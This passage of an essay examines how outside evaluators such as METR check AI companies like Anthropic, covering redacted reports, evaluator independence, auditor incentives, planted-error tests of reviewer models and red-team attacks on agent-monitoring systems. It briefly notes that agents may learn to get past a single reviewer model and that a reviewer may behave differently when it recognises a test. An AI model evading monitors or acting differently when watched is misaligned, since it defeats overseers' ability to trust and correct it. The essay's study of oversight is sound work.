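The argument is weaker against private disclosure. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a case against publishing the material does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee. A committee might leak the report, and it lacks METR's expertise.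 But it could choose a specialist to read the report, so that someone Anthropic had not selected would check METR's conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to relying on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for "verifying" or "auditing" to mean much, because there are no settled methods and companies seldom make standardised, testable claims. Even when financial auditors keep their working papers private, they apply public rules. AI safety has no such rules yet, and researchers can hardly develop them without access to the evidence.

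### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it received free tokens to run Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for analysing data. This is much better than a fee. But METR still depends on AI companies for access it can't get elsewhere, and it would have little to evaluate if they stopped inviting it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

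Gyges was writing in September, before METR criticised the August report. Those findings show that METR will publish conclusions Anthropic might not like, which counts against the suspicion that friendship keeps METR quiet, but doesn't resolve the point about authority. Anthropic also chooses among possible checkers. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

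Other AI companies have also promised to use outside checkers. Anthropic reports that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

If each AI company chooses its own auditor and, as is normal, pays it too, an auditor that hopes for a contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Factories in Gujarat hired their auditors this way, and the auditors reported what suited the factories. Auditors of AI companies would have the same incentive, although AI companies are under far more public scrutiny than a textile plant, and an auditor with a reputation to protect may resist pressure.

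Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An audit firm with a large contract from one AI company might fail that test. To avoid this, companies could follow the Gujarat experiment by paying into a common fund and having somebody else assign the auditors. That requires a pool of qualified auditors, which may still be small.

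Assigning auditors this way would not provide the established methods that Cotra finds missing. Until those methods exist, each auditor may have to rely largely on standards agreed with its client.

### Testing the checkers

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches false reports. If one report in 20 is false, a reviewer that approves everything will be right 95% of the time. A developer can measure this directly by planting errors in some reports and counting how many the reviewer catches.

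Suppose a developer mixes 50 reports known to be false into the normal flow, and each of two reviewers catches 40. Each reviewer's estimated miss rate is 20%, though with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. The developer can also count the reports that both reviewers missed, which should be about two if their errors are independent and ten if they always miss the same reports.

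Comparing what two reviewers find in real reports can't replace this. If there are 50 false reports and both reviewers catch the same 40, their agreement looks reassuring, but the comparison doesn't reveal the ten they both missed.

The planted errors must be real defects that a reviewer can find. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reported each planted defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. A miss was therefore unlikely to mean that the defect was impossible to find. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer model that recognises a test may review more carefully than usual.

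Outsiders can also attack a checking system directly. METR lists two examples from 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. These findings show that the companies' own testing had not been enough, though they don't show how often real agents exploit the vulnerabilities.

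Back-checks apply to people and organisations as well as models. A developer can have a colleague repeat a random sample of reviews, including those where the reviewer found nothing wrong. To back-check METR's assessment, another group would need access to the same confidential data. It could start with the benchmark analysis, where the result depended heavily on the method. Anthropic says it is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so it can evidently share confidential data with more than one outsider.

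Rotating the checker is a weaker safeguard, and it did not stop false readings in Gujarat, where the factory chose each replacement. An agent trained against a single reviewer model might learn to get past that one. Reviewer models are easy to rotate, and a developer can pick one at random after the agent has finished. Outside evaluators are harder to rotate, because each new team would need weeks to learn how the company works.

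Publishing disagreements lets readers see whether a checker ever objects. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and said the report had overlooked ways research might speed up substantially. Anyone can compare that criticism with the report.

When an evaluator and a company edit a report together, readers can't easily see where they disagreed. Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this, but readers can't see what changed. Disagreements would be visible if the evaluator published its own draft, with only confidential details removed, and the company replied separately.
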